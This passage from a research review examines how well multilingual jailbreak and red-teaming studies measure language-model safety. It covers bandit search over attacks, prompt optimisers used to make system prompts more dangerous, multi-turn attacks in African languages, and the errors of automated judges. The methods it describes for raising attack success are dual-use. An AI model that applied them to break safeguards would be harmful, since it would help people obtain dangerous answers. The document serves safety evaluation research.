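The measured and calculated rates are close, but the calculated rate is too high because some requests are harder than others. The bandit may therefore have learned something useful, but confirming this would require a run that picked styles at random. *Red-Bandit* mainly compares its method with other attack methods, using AdvBench figures for them from an earlier paper. On AdvBench, an attack counted as successful as long as the answer contained no refusal phrase.

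The ranking of the two bandit rules also varied. With ten tries on AdvBench, UCB beat the simpler rule on three of the six target models, tied on two and did worse on one. With ten tries on HarmBench, the simpler rule did better on five of six models.

In 2026, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, tested three prompt optimisers from DSPy, a software framework that improves prompts automatically. The optimisers searched for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message, that would make answers to harmful requests more dangerous. GPT-5.1 scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The average scores were:

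| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| After MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| After GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| After SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

MIPROv2 is the Bayesian strategy, from the work by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues described earlier. GEPA has a language model reflect on the results and rewrite the prompt, and SIMBA improves the prompt over small batches of examples. SIMBA came first on all four models. The paper's text ranks GEPA second, but its table puts MIPROv2 second on Llama and Qwen, and MIPROv2 also has a higher average than GEPA over the four models.

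This ranking is poor evidence about Bayesian optimisation. The optimisers ran with different amounts of search: MIPROv2 on its medium setting, GEPA on its light setting with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and SIMBA for up to four steps. All the experiments used a single random seed. The baseline is a single starting prompt, so the rise on Qwen from 0.09 to 0.79 shows only that searching for a prompt beats not searching. Trying many random prompts and keeping the most dangerous would also raise the score, and Shamsi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

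### When guidance paid off

The trials broadly agree with the theoretical prediction that guidance brings larger relative gains where random selection rarely succeeds. The aggressive bandit multiplied the success rate by about 5 on Llama 3 70B, where random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time, and by 2.3 on Mistral, where it succeeded 25.2% of the time. Even a success rate of 100% on Mistral would have been only about 4 times the random rate. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, the largest gain, a factor of 13, also came from the pool with the lowest random success rate.

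Theory also predicts that guidance depends on a good measure of similarity. Zymet and colleagues tested this by changing the embeddings that the bandit used to compare texts. The bandit learned faster and succeeded more often with embeddings trained to place texts with similar meanings close together than with embeddings from a general language model.

For a bandit algorithm to help, its options also have to differ in how often they succeed. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) used bandits to choose among known jailbreaks, whose average success rates ranged from 5% for writing the request in Morse code to 73% for the strongest. With a range this wide, choosing the right jailbreak can greatly increase the success rate.

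*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests methods that choose which prompts to repeat, to measure a model's behaviour with fewer answers. On one general benchmark, they needed less than half as many answers as a method that repeated every prompt equally often. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, they had little advantage because the model treated nearly all the prompts the same way.

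Languages could resemble either case. In the 2023 MultiJail tests, a search on ChatGPT that quickly settled on Bengali could have nearly tripled its success rate. By 2025, plain AdvBench requests in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu almost never worked on GPT-4o, so a search over those languages would have had almost no successes to learn from. Under the adversarial prompt that Atil and colleagues used, GPT-4o was again far weaker in Bengali than in English, so it is worth learning which language to use.

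### What carries over to languages

Searches found no trial that compares random selection with Bayesian optimisation over languages and their order. Among the nearest work, MM-ART, from Singhania and colleagues, does not search over the choice of language. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Jailbreak Prompts* (Ding, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that moves through a graph whose points are languages, writing and testing multilingual prompts as it goes. A path through this graph is a sequence of languages, so the method could in principle search over order. The paper's abstract reports higher success rates than a baseline on three open models but mentions no comparison with random paths. In *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement*, Cahyono (2026) found that using a model's internals to choose which words to translate beat random code-switching, but without a separate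 rewording step it did worse than random in 14 of 18 comparisons.

The English-only trials are good evidence that guided search can learn which requests are likely to succeed. This should carry over to multilingual testing, because a translated request keeps its topic. The trials are much weaker evidence that a search could learn which languages or orders to use. The aggressive bandit concentrated on certain kinds of request but hardly narrowed its choice of tactics, using about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes against Mistral. Zymet and colleagues inferred that their targets were guarded against particular kinds of request but not necessarily against particular kinds of tactic. If languages behave like tactics, a guided multilingual search could beat random selection by a wide margin while learning little about which languages to use.

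Lee and colleagues used 5,000 to 20,000 queries per search, and Zymet and colleagues used 10,000. Their results don't show whether guidance would help in a multilingual test with a few hundred queries, where the search would have far fewer successes to learn from.

Judges that are less reliable in some languages could distort the results of guided search more than those of random selection. Suppose that attacks truly succeed 10% of the time in each of ten languages, and that the judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful in nine of them but 20% in Bengali. With random selection, about a quarter of the recorded successes would be false. A guided search would record a success rate of 28% in Bengali and about 12% elsewhere, so it would shift towards Bengali, where nearly two thirds of the recorded successes would be false. The judge's errors would make the model appear weaker in Bengali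 than in the other languages.

Measuring diversity is also harder across languages. Translations of the same request share few words, so the overlap score that Lee and colleagues used would count ten translations as ten very different failures. Embeddings that give translations nearly the same vectors could instead lead a trial to count a weakness in ten languages as a single failure. Multilingual trials should therefore report the numbers of distinct requests and distinct languages separately.

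Even a search that finds many failures is a poor way to compare languages, because it stops testing languages that look unpromising. If attacks in Swahili succeed 20% of the time, the first five will all fail about a third of the time, and a greedy search might then never return to Swahili. The search may also use different attacks in different languages. Addagada had software that chose attacks with a bandit, but used a single fixed attack for the multilingual tests so that the search could not distort the comparison.

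A direct trial need not take many queries. Ten languages form 90 ordered pairs, so a tester could send a model 50 requests in every two-language version with 4,500 queries and save the verdicts. Any search strategy could then be run on the saved verdicts hundreds of times without further queries, which would provide the repeated runs that most of these studies lack. If the model's answers vary, the tester could save several verdicts for each version and draw one at random each time a search tries that version.

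Four searches would show where any gain comes from:

- Random selection of both requests and languages.
- A search that learns which requests succeed but picks the languages at random.
- A search that also learns which pairs of languages succeed, but picks their order at random.
- A search that learns about requests, languages and order.

Each search should run on the same small budget, such as 200 queries. If the second search does as well as the third, learning about languages adds nothing at that budget. If the third does as well as the fourth, the same is true of learning about order. In that case, comparing the saved verdicts for the two orders of each pair across all 50 requests would help show whether order has no effect on the model or has an effect that the search can't learn in 200 queries.

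## Statistical studies of what the success rates measure

A search over languages uses the judge's verdicts as feedback, but a raw success rate combines verdicts that have different causes. An answer may count as harmful because the model's safeguards are weak, the request hardly needed refusing, a mistranslation changed the request, or the judge made a mistake. An answer may count as safe because the model refused or because it didn't understand the question.

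Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must represent quantities that are meaningful to compare, which rules out comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try. Second, each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The second condition is harder to check across languages, and it can fail even when the tester has matched the requests, settings and number of attempts.

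### Doubtful requests and broken answers

Some test requests should not count as harmful, and a model that answers them looks less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published list of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found many that did not break the developers' rules under any reasonable reading. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

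Misunderstood requests lower the measured success rate. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) breaks down the non-harmful answers that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave to translated requests. Misunderstanding accounted for 19.9% to 45.5% of these answers, depending on the language. Another 7.2% to 29.1% were generic answers, which could reflect confusion or withholding help without openly refusing. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Where models understood little, their apparent safety mostly came from not engaging with the request.

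The limit on answer length can affect comparisons between languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) cut answers off at 768 tokens. Non-English scripts need more tokens for the same content, so the limit cut off more of the non-English answers and made them look less harmful. Refusals usually come in the first sentences, so the limit should have had little effect on refusal rates.

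Dropping broken answers from the count can bias the success rate. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic requests. Its published Amharic rate of 9.0% therefore covers only the requests it answered, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

### An item response model of safety

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, apply it to safety. The language model takes the place of the pupil, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. For request i, model j and language L, the predicted chance of a safe answer is

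P(safe) = σ( α[i] × ( (θ[j] + δ[j, L]) − (β[i] + γ[L] + τ[i, L]) ) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | What it describes | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Safer answers everywhere |
| δ | The model's departure from θ in one language | Safer answers from that model in that language |
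| β | The difficulty of the request in English | Less safe answers to that request |
| γ | The general difficulty of the language | Less safe answers from all models in that language |
| τ | The extra difficulty of one request in one language | Less safe answers to that request in that language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | A bigger response to all the other terms |

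English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1 and α = 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili, let δ be −0.2 and γ be 0.3. If τ is zero, the chance is σ(1.5), or 82%. If τ is 1.5, the chance falls to 50%. With α = 2, the three chances become 98%, 95% and 50%.

The equation alone can't separate all of these terms, because raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor requests whose difficulty seemed to vary little between languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other requests, they used a prior (a starting assumption) that keeps τ near zero unless there is clear evidence in the data for a different value. In simulations, this way of choosing anchors failed when half of the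 requests became harder, and it then did worse than picking anchors at random.

The same ambiguity exists between γ and δ, because raising γ and every model's δ by the same amount also changes nothing. Only the priors separate the two. The values of δ are therefore better evidence of how models differ from each other in Swahili than of how weak they all are in it.

The equation also has no term for misunderstanding or for judge errors. If a judge raises more false alarms in Javanese, they will appear in the fitted model as a safety weakness in that language. Zhang and colleagues handled both problems with separate checks.

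The study used the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages and sent each version ten times to each of 61 model configurations, which gave 1.9 million answers. The configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each with up to four settings for the randomness of its answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers.

The method gives each model a single θ because models that refused one kind of harm tended to refuse the others. Zhang and colleagues interpret this correlation as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, but the correlation alone doesn't establish one. A developer that does thorough safety training presumably covers every category, which would produce the same pattern even if each kind of refusal worked differently inside the model.

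### Models that were weakest in English

For 22 of the 61 configurations, harmful answers were more common in English than in any of the other nine languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic. The 22 are far from independent, because different settings of the same model behave alike. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, the count was 6 of 16. That is nearly the same proportion, but much weaker evidence than 22 independent cases would be.

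Most of the reversal comes from Grok. The table gives its rates of harmful answers in English and the three low-resource languages, before and after removing answers that showed the model hadn't understood the language, along with those that the provider had blocked:

| Language | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
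| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The correction changed very little, but the check was lenient. It counted any engagement with the content as understanding, so a vague or half-confused answer would have passed. Better evidence comes from 300 answers that Zhang and colleagues read themselves. The models that produced them were weakest in English, where they complied in detail, and they gave short refusals in low-resource languages.

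The Grok models that answer without a separate reasoning stage had the widest gap, with success rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning models had 10.0% and 6.8%. Grok is also why English had the highest rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations. The pooled figure is a poor guide to the other developers' models, and several GPT models were weakest in Swahili or Javanese.

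A repeat on XSafety, the request set from *All Languages Matter*, again found 22 configurations that were weakest in English, this time out of 53. Zhang and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the two groups of 22 differ, with eight of the Grok configurations replaced by eight GPT configurations. The repeat supports the claim that some models are weakest in English, but it is weaker evidence about which ones. It also used one answer per request instead of ten.

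They have no explanation of the reversal in terms of the models' internals. It might occur because requests written by English speakers work best in English, but then it should appear in every developer's models, and it appears in only some developers'.

### Requests that fail in particular languages

The τ values identify requests that are unusually likely to succeed in a particular language, after allowing for the overall effects of the model, the request and the language. In Javanese, 44% of requests were clearly harder for the models to handle safely than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

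A question about hot-wiring a car accounts for seven of the 15 highest values, which range from 5.03 in Italian to 8.20 in Bengali and 8.56 in Swahili. The native speaker who checked the Bengali version found that it asked how to warm up a car. Another high value in Bengali came from a question about selling drugs to children, in which the translator had rendered "drugs" as "medicine".

An answer to a question about warming up a car should be harmless, yet the judge marked 57% of the Bengali answers as unsafe. Either many of the models guessed the original meaning or the judge counted harmless answers as harmful. The published figures don't show which happened, and either way, it is unclear whether the high τ measures weaker refusal in Bengali.

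Zhang and colleagues also conclude that high τ values cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the top 100 pairs of request and language, theft has the highest average τ, 4.02 over 18 pairs, but at least seven of those pairs come from the car question. Without them, the average for theft would be about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination, the paper's example of an abstract harm with low values. The average for weapons, 2.70 over 16 pairs, doesn't depend on the car question.

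Translation faults explain only about 1% of the overall variation in τ and matter mainly at the extremes. Among the highest values, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. Native speakers also reviewed 30 pairs with extreme τ values and perfect translations, and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

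The models also gave mixed answers more often in low-resource languages, refusing a request in some of the ten runs and complying in others. This affects studies that count a request as successful if any attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of the answers from two Llama 2 models and found that the average success rate per attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more of them had a small chance of success. A low-resource language could look worse than English for the same reason, even if the average success rates per attempt were equal.

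### Predicting the next result

If these terms capture something real, they should predict results that weren't used to fit the statistical model. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways, holding out all the models from one developer, all the results in one language, or a random fifth of the results. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

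| Information used | New developer | New language | Random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the language | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| Average for the model | 0.500 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Average for the model in that language | 0.541 | 0.500 | 0.711 |
| Average for the request in that language | 0.863 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Item response model without τ | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| Full item response model | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.939 |

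Language alone has almost no predictive value, partly because models from different developers show opposite patterns across languages. Even within a single model, adding the language raises the score by only 0.010. Information about the request helps far more. This is consistent with the search trials, which suggested that a guided search may gain most of its advantage by learning which requests work.

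Language still matters in combination with the request. On the random fifth, adding τ raises the item response model's score from 0.887 to 0.939, so some requests are predictably weaker in particular languages. A search that treats requests and languages separately would miss these combinations.

A simple lookup of how other models had handled the same request in the same language was the best predictor for a new developer's models, scoring 0.863. Results from other models are a useful starting point for a new search, as with the bandit trained on Mistral.

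The item response model scores 0.875 on a new language, while the lookup falls to chance because it has no data for that language. This result is weaker than it looks because none of the simple baselines used a request's average in the other languages. Combining that average with the language model's own record might have done nearly as well.

### Conditional bypass rates

Researchers can also control for the difficulty of a request by taking only the requests that a model answered safely in English and measuring the share that get an unsafe answer in translation. An October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages found bypass rates between 21.9% and 44.4%. Nine of the ten models changed rank when the researchers changed the rule for which requests to include, called the conditioning scheme.

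An invented example shows how that can happen. Two models receive the same 200 requests, first in English and then in translation:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 180 | 120 |
| Of these, unsafe in translation | 54 (30%) | 30 (25%) |
| Unsafe in English | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, also unsafe in translation | 15 (75%) | 60 (75%) |
| Unsafe in translation, all 200 requests | 69 (34.5%) | 90 (45%) |
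| Unsafe in translation, the 110 requests that both models answered safely in English | 22 (20%) | 27 (24.5%) |

Model B has a lower conditional rate than model A but a higher raw rate, because each model's conditional rate counts only the requests that model answered safely in English. B failed on most of the difficult requests in English, so its conditional rate covers mainly easy ones, while A's includes many difficult ones. Comparing the models on the 110 requests that both answered safely in English removes this advantage, and A then has the lower rate. However, the shared set shrinks with every model added, and the weakest model largely determines which requests it contains.

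The raw rate measures how often a model gives harmful answers in Swahili. The conditional rate comes closer to measuring how much safety the model loses when the language changes, but it counts only answers that went from safe to unsafe. Five of the 20 requests that A answered unsafely in English got a safe answer in translation, and the 30% figure excludes them.

Random variation between runs also contributes to a conditional rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering any request unsafely, whatever the language. Of the requests it answers safely in English, about 10% will still get an unsafe answer in translation, which gives a positive bypass rate although language has no effect. A model that is weakest in English would also have a positive bypass rate. Researchers can account for this by sending the safe requests again in English and comparing the rate of unsafe answers with the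 rate in translation.

Degenerate translations, such as text that repeats itself or omits most of the request, can also distort the success rate. If 20 of the 180 translations for model A were unusable and drew only harmless replies, the rate among the usable ones would be 54 out of 160, or 33.8%. Translation software fails more often in some languages than in others, so these failures can change how the languages rank.

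The pattern by language family is hard to interpret. Welo Data, a commercial data supplier, reports in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) that safety gaps are smaller in Austronesian and Indo-European languages than in other families. The company attributes the differences mainly to how much data exists for each family. It found that a language's usual word order, such as subject-verb-object, had no meaningful effect, but the two-turn attacks of Xu and colleagues tended to work better in languages with a word order unlike that of English. Neither result concerns the order of languages within a prompt.

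### How a judge can create a gap

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors. If r is the true success rate, d is the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, then on average

measured rate = d × r + f × (1 − r)

With a detection rate of 90%, this gives:

| True success rate | False alarms | Measured success rate |
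|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.9% |

The first two rows could be the same model in two languages, equally safe in both, but the judge makes it look much less safe in one. The middle two rows are more worrying because the true rates differ by a factor of ten while the measured rates are the same. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare, as they now are for plain translated requests to many leading models.

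A judge can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true success rate and still produce different measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge detects 90% of harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Because false alarms raise the measured rate and missed harmful answers lower it, readers can't correct the rates if a study reports only accuracy.

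If the error rates are known, the corrected success rate is r = (measured rate − f) / (d − f). For the first row, this gives (18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 10%, the correct value. Estimating f well takes many labelled answers, though. If people check 50 safe answers and find five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%, and the corrected success rate from 17% down to zero. With 500 safe answers and 50 false alarms, the range for the success rate narrows to about 6% to 13%.

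### How accurate judges are outside English

Recent checks suggest that judges often get worse in low-resource languages, but the checks are small and not all of them agree. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two safety classifiers with human labels on 50 MultiJail requests per language:

| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
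| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

The human annotators read Korean translations made by GPT-5, so translation errors could account for some of the disagreement in the other three languages. The 70% for Swahili is based on 50 answers, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The gap between Korean and Swahili is too large to be sampling error alone, but it is unclear from the figures whether the Swahili errors were mostly false alarms or missed harms.

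*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) offers a reason to expect such a decline. Models identified the topic of a text about as accurately in translation, but their accuracy at judging toxicity fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A judge may therefore identify an answer's topic correctly and still misjudge whether the answer is harmful. Human translators produced the Swahili test items, while a language model produced the Tamil ones, and accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. A machine-translated validation set could make a judge look better than it is.

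Larger models used as judges have done better in some checks. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports moderate to substantial agreement between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators in 12 South Asian languages, with a score of about 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three models matched human labels about 94% of the time on average. However, these judges were instructed to count incoherent answers as safe, so high agreement would not separate refusal from failure to understand.

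The item response study has the most detailed comparison of judges. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 9,450 answers, and their agreement, on the same kind of scale, ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean. They disagreed on 17.7% of answers for the 100 combinations of request and language with the most extreme τ values, against 9.8% elsewhere. Across all answers, τ was only weakly related to disagreement, so judge errors probably don't explain most of the τ values. The most extreme values still deserve a human check.

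Agreement with the two human judges looked excellent in some languages and was perfect in Swahili. The Swahili score is based on 30 answers, which the judges read through Google Translate. Even with no disagreements in 30 answers, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 10%.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 2.3 times DeepSeek's when GPT-5.2 was the judge (6.45% against 2.79%) and 4 times DeepSeek's when Gemini was the judge (7.77% against 1.95%). GPT-5.2 may be lenient towards GPT-4o mini because they have the same developer, or Gemini may be stricter towards it.

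Developers now claim that their guardrail classifiers cover up to 119 languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the classifiers' multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation of English safety data and that independent tests are less encouraging. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that researchers validate a judge in every language they use it for and say where they haven't. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the same for every target model and attack method. A multilingual trial would need both kinds of validation, with false alarms and missed harms reported separately.

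### Why a search collects the judge's errors

A search that maximises the judge's score counts false alarms as successes, which is why the guided search in the earlier example shifted towards Bengali. Graded scores have this problem even when the judge is equally noisy in every language. Suppose 200 candidates are equally harmless and the judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the search keeps the candidate with the highest score, that score will be about 27 points too high on average.

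Counting a request as broken if any attempt works has a similar effect. If a model safely refuses a request in all ten languages and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 18%. If the judge wrongly flags 10%, the chance is 65%. Most of the apparent successes in a pooled multilingual rate could therefore be errors, even when the judge is right about 90% of safe answers.

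The attack itself can also cause these errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that some common judges mistake made-up or confused answers for harmful ones, and suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may produce more such answers. Heavy mixing of languages could plausibly do the same. A search might then settle on mixtures that confuse the target instead of ones that get past its refusals.

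A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and compared the success rates when the final judge or a separate scorer chose the best one. The rate was only modestly lower with the separate scorer. The scorer's developers had trained it in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two probably shared many errors. For a multilingual search, a judge from another developer or one that reads the answer in translation would be a better check, and native speakers would be better still.

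Human reviewers can check a random sample of the answers that the judge marked as harmful in each language, rather than label every answer. In the example with a true rate of 10%, they would confirm half of the recorded successes in the language with a measured rate of 18%, and about 83% in the language with 10.8%. Multiplying each measured rate by the share confirmed gives 9% in both languages. The remaining percentage point is harm that the judge missed, which testers can find only by also checking answers marked as safe.

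## Tests by native speakers, governments and developers

Besides checking the judge's labels, native speakers can correct stiff or wrong wording in a machine translation, add local detail it lacks, and tell whether an answer would be useful to the person who asked for it.

### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* uses a similar test, built from 400 requests in English. Of these, 172 were taken from existing lists and rewritten around Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials, and the other 228 were written for the study. A native speaker translated the set into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. For Yoruba, a native linguist corrected Google's translations.

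Each of six models received every version once. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 120 answers per model, with separate scores for harm, helpfulness and whether the model had understood the request.

| Model | Harmful: English / Pidgin / Yoruba | Understood: English / Pidgin / Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 12% / 6% | 98% / 98% / 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% / 23% / 41% | 50% / 55% / 72% |
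| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% / 31% / 31% | 74% / 68% / 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 46% / 11% | 82% / 50% / 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% / 28% / 1% | 99% / 87% / 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% / 48% / 25% | 68% / 52% / 28% |

The Pidgin results for Qwen and the larger Llama fit the mismatched generalisation hypothesis well. Both models still understood most requests, and both gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. The larger Llama's refusal rate was nearly the same in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), but its other answers became more harmful. Counting only refusals would have missed this change.

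In Yoruba, Qwen and the smaller Llama look safe only because they understood almost none of the requests. The smaller Llama gave more harmful answers than the number of requests it understood, perhaps because it sometimes repeated a request word for word and some requests were abusive. GPT-4o mini is the clearest failure. Its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled.

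The comprehension scores are not fully comparable between models. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of plain English requests. Its refusal rate and comprehension score in English add up to 97%, so the annotators probably counted most of its refusals as showing no understanding. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests and still scored 98%. One possible reason is that Gemini explained more of its refusals, which would show that it had understood the requests.

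### Conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski, of Stellenbosch University, compared machine translation with native speakers in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. The study covered English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Its seven target models, from five developers, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026.

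Marx and Dunaiski translated their material with Google Translate, translated it back into English and measured how closely the result matched the original. They kept only items that scored more than one standard deviation above their language's average on three measures. This left 47 single requests from MultiJail and 55 conversations from a collection of 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks.

The single requests rarely produced harmful answers. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Marx and Dunaiski contrast the low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for Swahili on ChatGPT in 2023, and credit better safeguards for the drop. However, the 2023 figure comes from tests that put an English jailbreak before each request. Without the jailbreak, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili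 was 7.94%, so the comparison is not evidence that translation alone has become less effective.

Conversations worked far more often. In the automated version, software sent the messages of each conversation one after another, whatever the model replied. In the human version, a native speaker improved the machine-translated opening message and then continued the conversation freely, with the original English messages as a guide and a limit of ten messages. The table shows the share of conversations that produced a harmful answer:

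| Language | Automated | Native speakers | Difference in points | Range between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 | 79.5% to 93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 | 86.7% to 91.0% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 | one speaker |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 | 29.2% to 78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 | 36.7% to 74.1% |
| Published average | 59.8% | 75.8% | +16.0 | |

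The published averages overstate the gain a little. Weighting the five languages equally gives 72.1% for the native speakers, a rise of 12 points instead of the published 16. The published figure probably gives extra weight to Afrikaans, which had the highest success rate and, in the paper's breakdown by model, the most conversations.

English had the highest automated success rate, but every conversation in the collection had already worked in English, and the software, unlike MM-ART, could not adapt a conversation when a translated message failed. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict MM-ART's finding that conversations in other languages were more dangerous.

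### Does translation quality decide the outcome?

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. Their comparison of software with human testers only weakly supports this, because the success rate also rose by 15.3 points in English, which needed no translation. That rise was larger than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. Better translation may have helped in those two languages, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the human testers' other advantages.

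One advantage human testers had was that they could respond to what the model had just written. They also stopped and recorded a success as soon as they judged an answer harmful, while the researchers labelled the answers from the automated tests after translating them back into English. The automated success rates cover all seven models, while the human ones cover only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The human tests therefore left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in four of the five languages, but also GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, two of the most vulnerable.

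Success rates varied more between individual testers than between the two methods. One isiZulu speaker succeeded in 29.2% of conversations and another in 78.8%, compared with 49.1% for the software. Each language had three speakers, except Kiswahili, which had one, so a different choice of speakers could have changed the ranking of the languages.

Their other evidence is correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation scores and success rates. Correlations this high are implausible for individual conversations that either succeed or fail, so they probably compare averages for whole languages. With only four languages, even a correlation of 0.92 could plausibly arise by chance. Afrikaans and Kiswahili, which have the better translations, also have more text on the web. Each makes up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, against 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa. The models may therefore be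 worse at isiXhosa regardless of translation quality.

In their item response study, Zhang and colleagues found almost no overall relationship between translation faults and τ, the extra difficulty of one request in one language. Translation faults explained about 1% of the variation in τ, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because native speakers had translated most of the requests that Zhang and colleagues used, so there were few bad translations to have an effect. The value of τ also excludes anything that affects a whole language equally. If machine translation made every isiXhosa message a little awkward, this would appear in the statistical model as general difficulty of the language, and τ would barely change.

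Translation faults can also raise or lower the success rate. The mistranslated question about hot-wiring a car drew unusually many answers marked as harmful, while a garbled message in a conversation usually fails to draw a harmful answer. These effects partly cancel in an overall correlation. Conversations are also more vulnerable to translation faults than single questions, because each message depends on the earlier ones. If each message has a 95% chance of keeping its meaning, all five messages in a conversation keep theirs 77% of the time, but at 85% per message this falls to 44%.

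Translation quality could therefore matter a great deal for multi-turn attacks in languages that software translates badly, but very little for single requests that people have translated well. To test this, native speakers could correct every message in the 55 conversations, and software could then send both versions to the same models without adapting either.

### English and Mexican Spanish

Differences between languages remain even when translations are good. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish, a variety of a high-resource language. They used 363 scenarios written in English by 26 experienced red-teamers, each in a text-only and a text-and-image version. Two native speakers translated the scenarios, and a third checked the translations.

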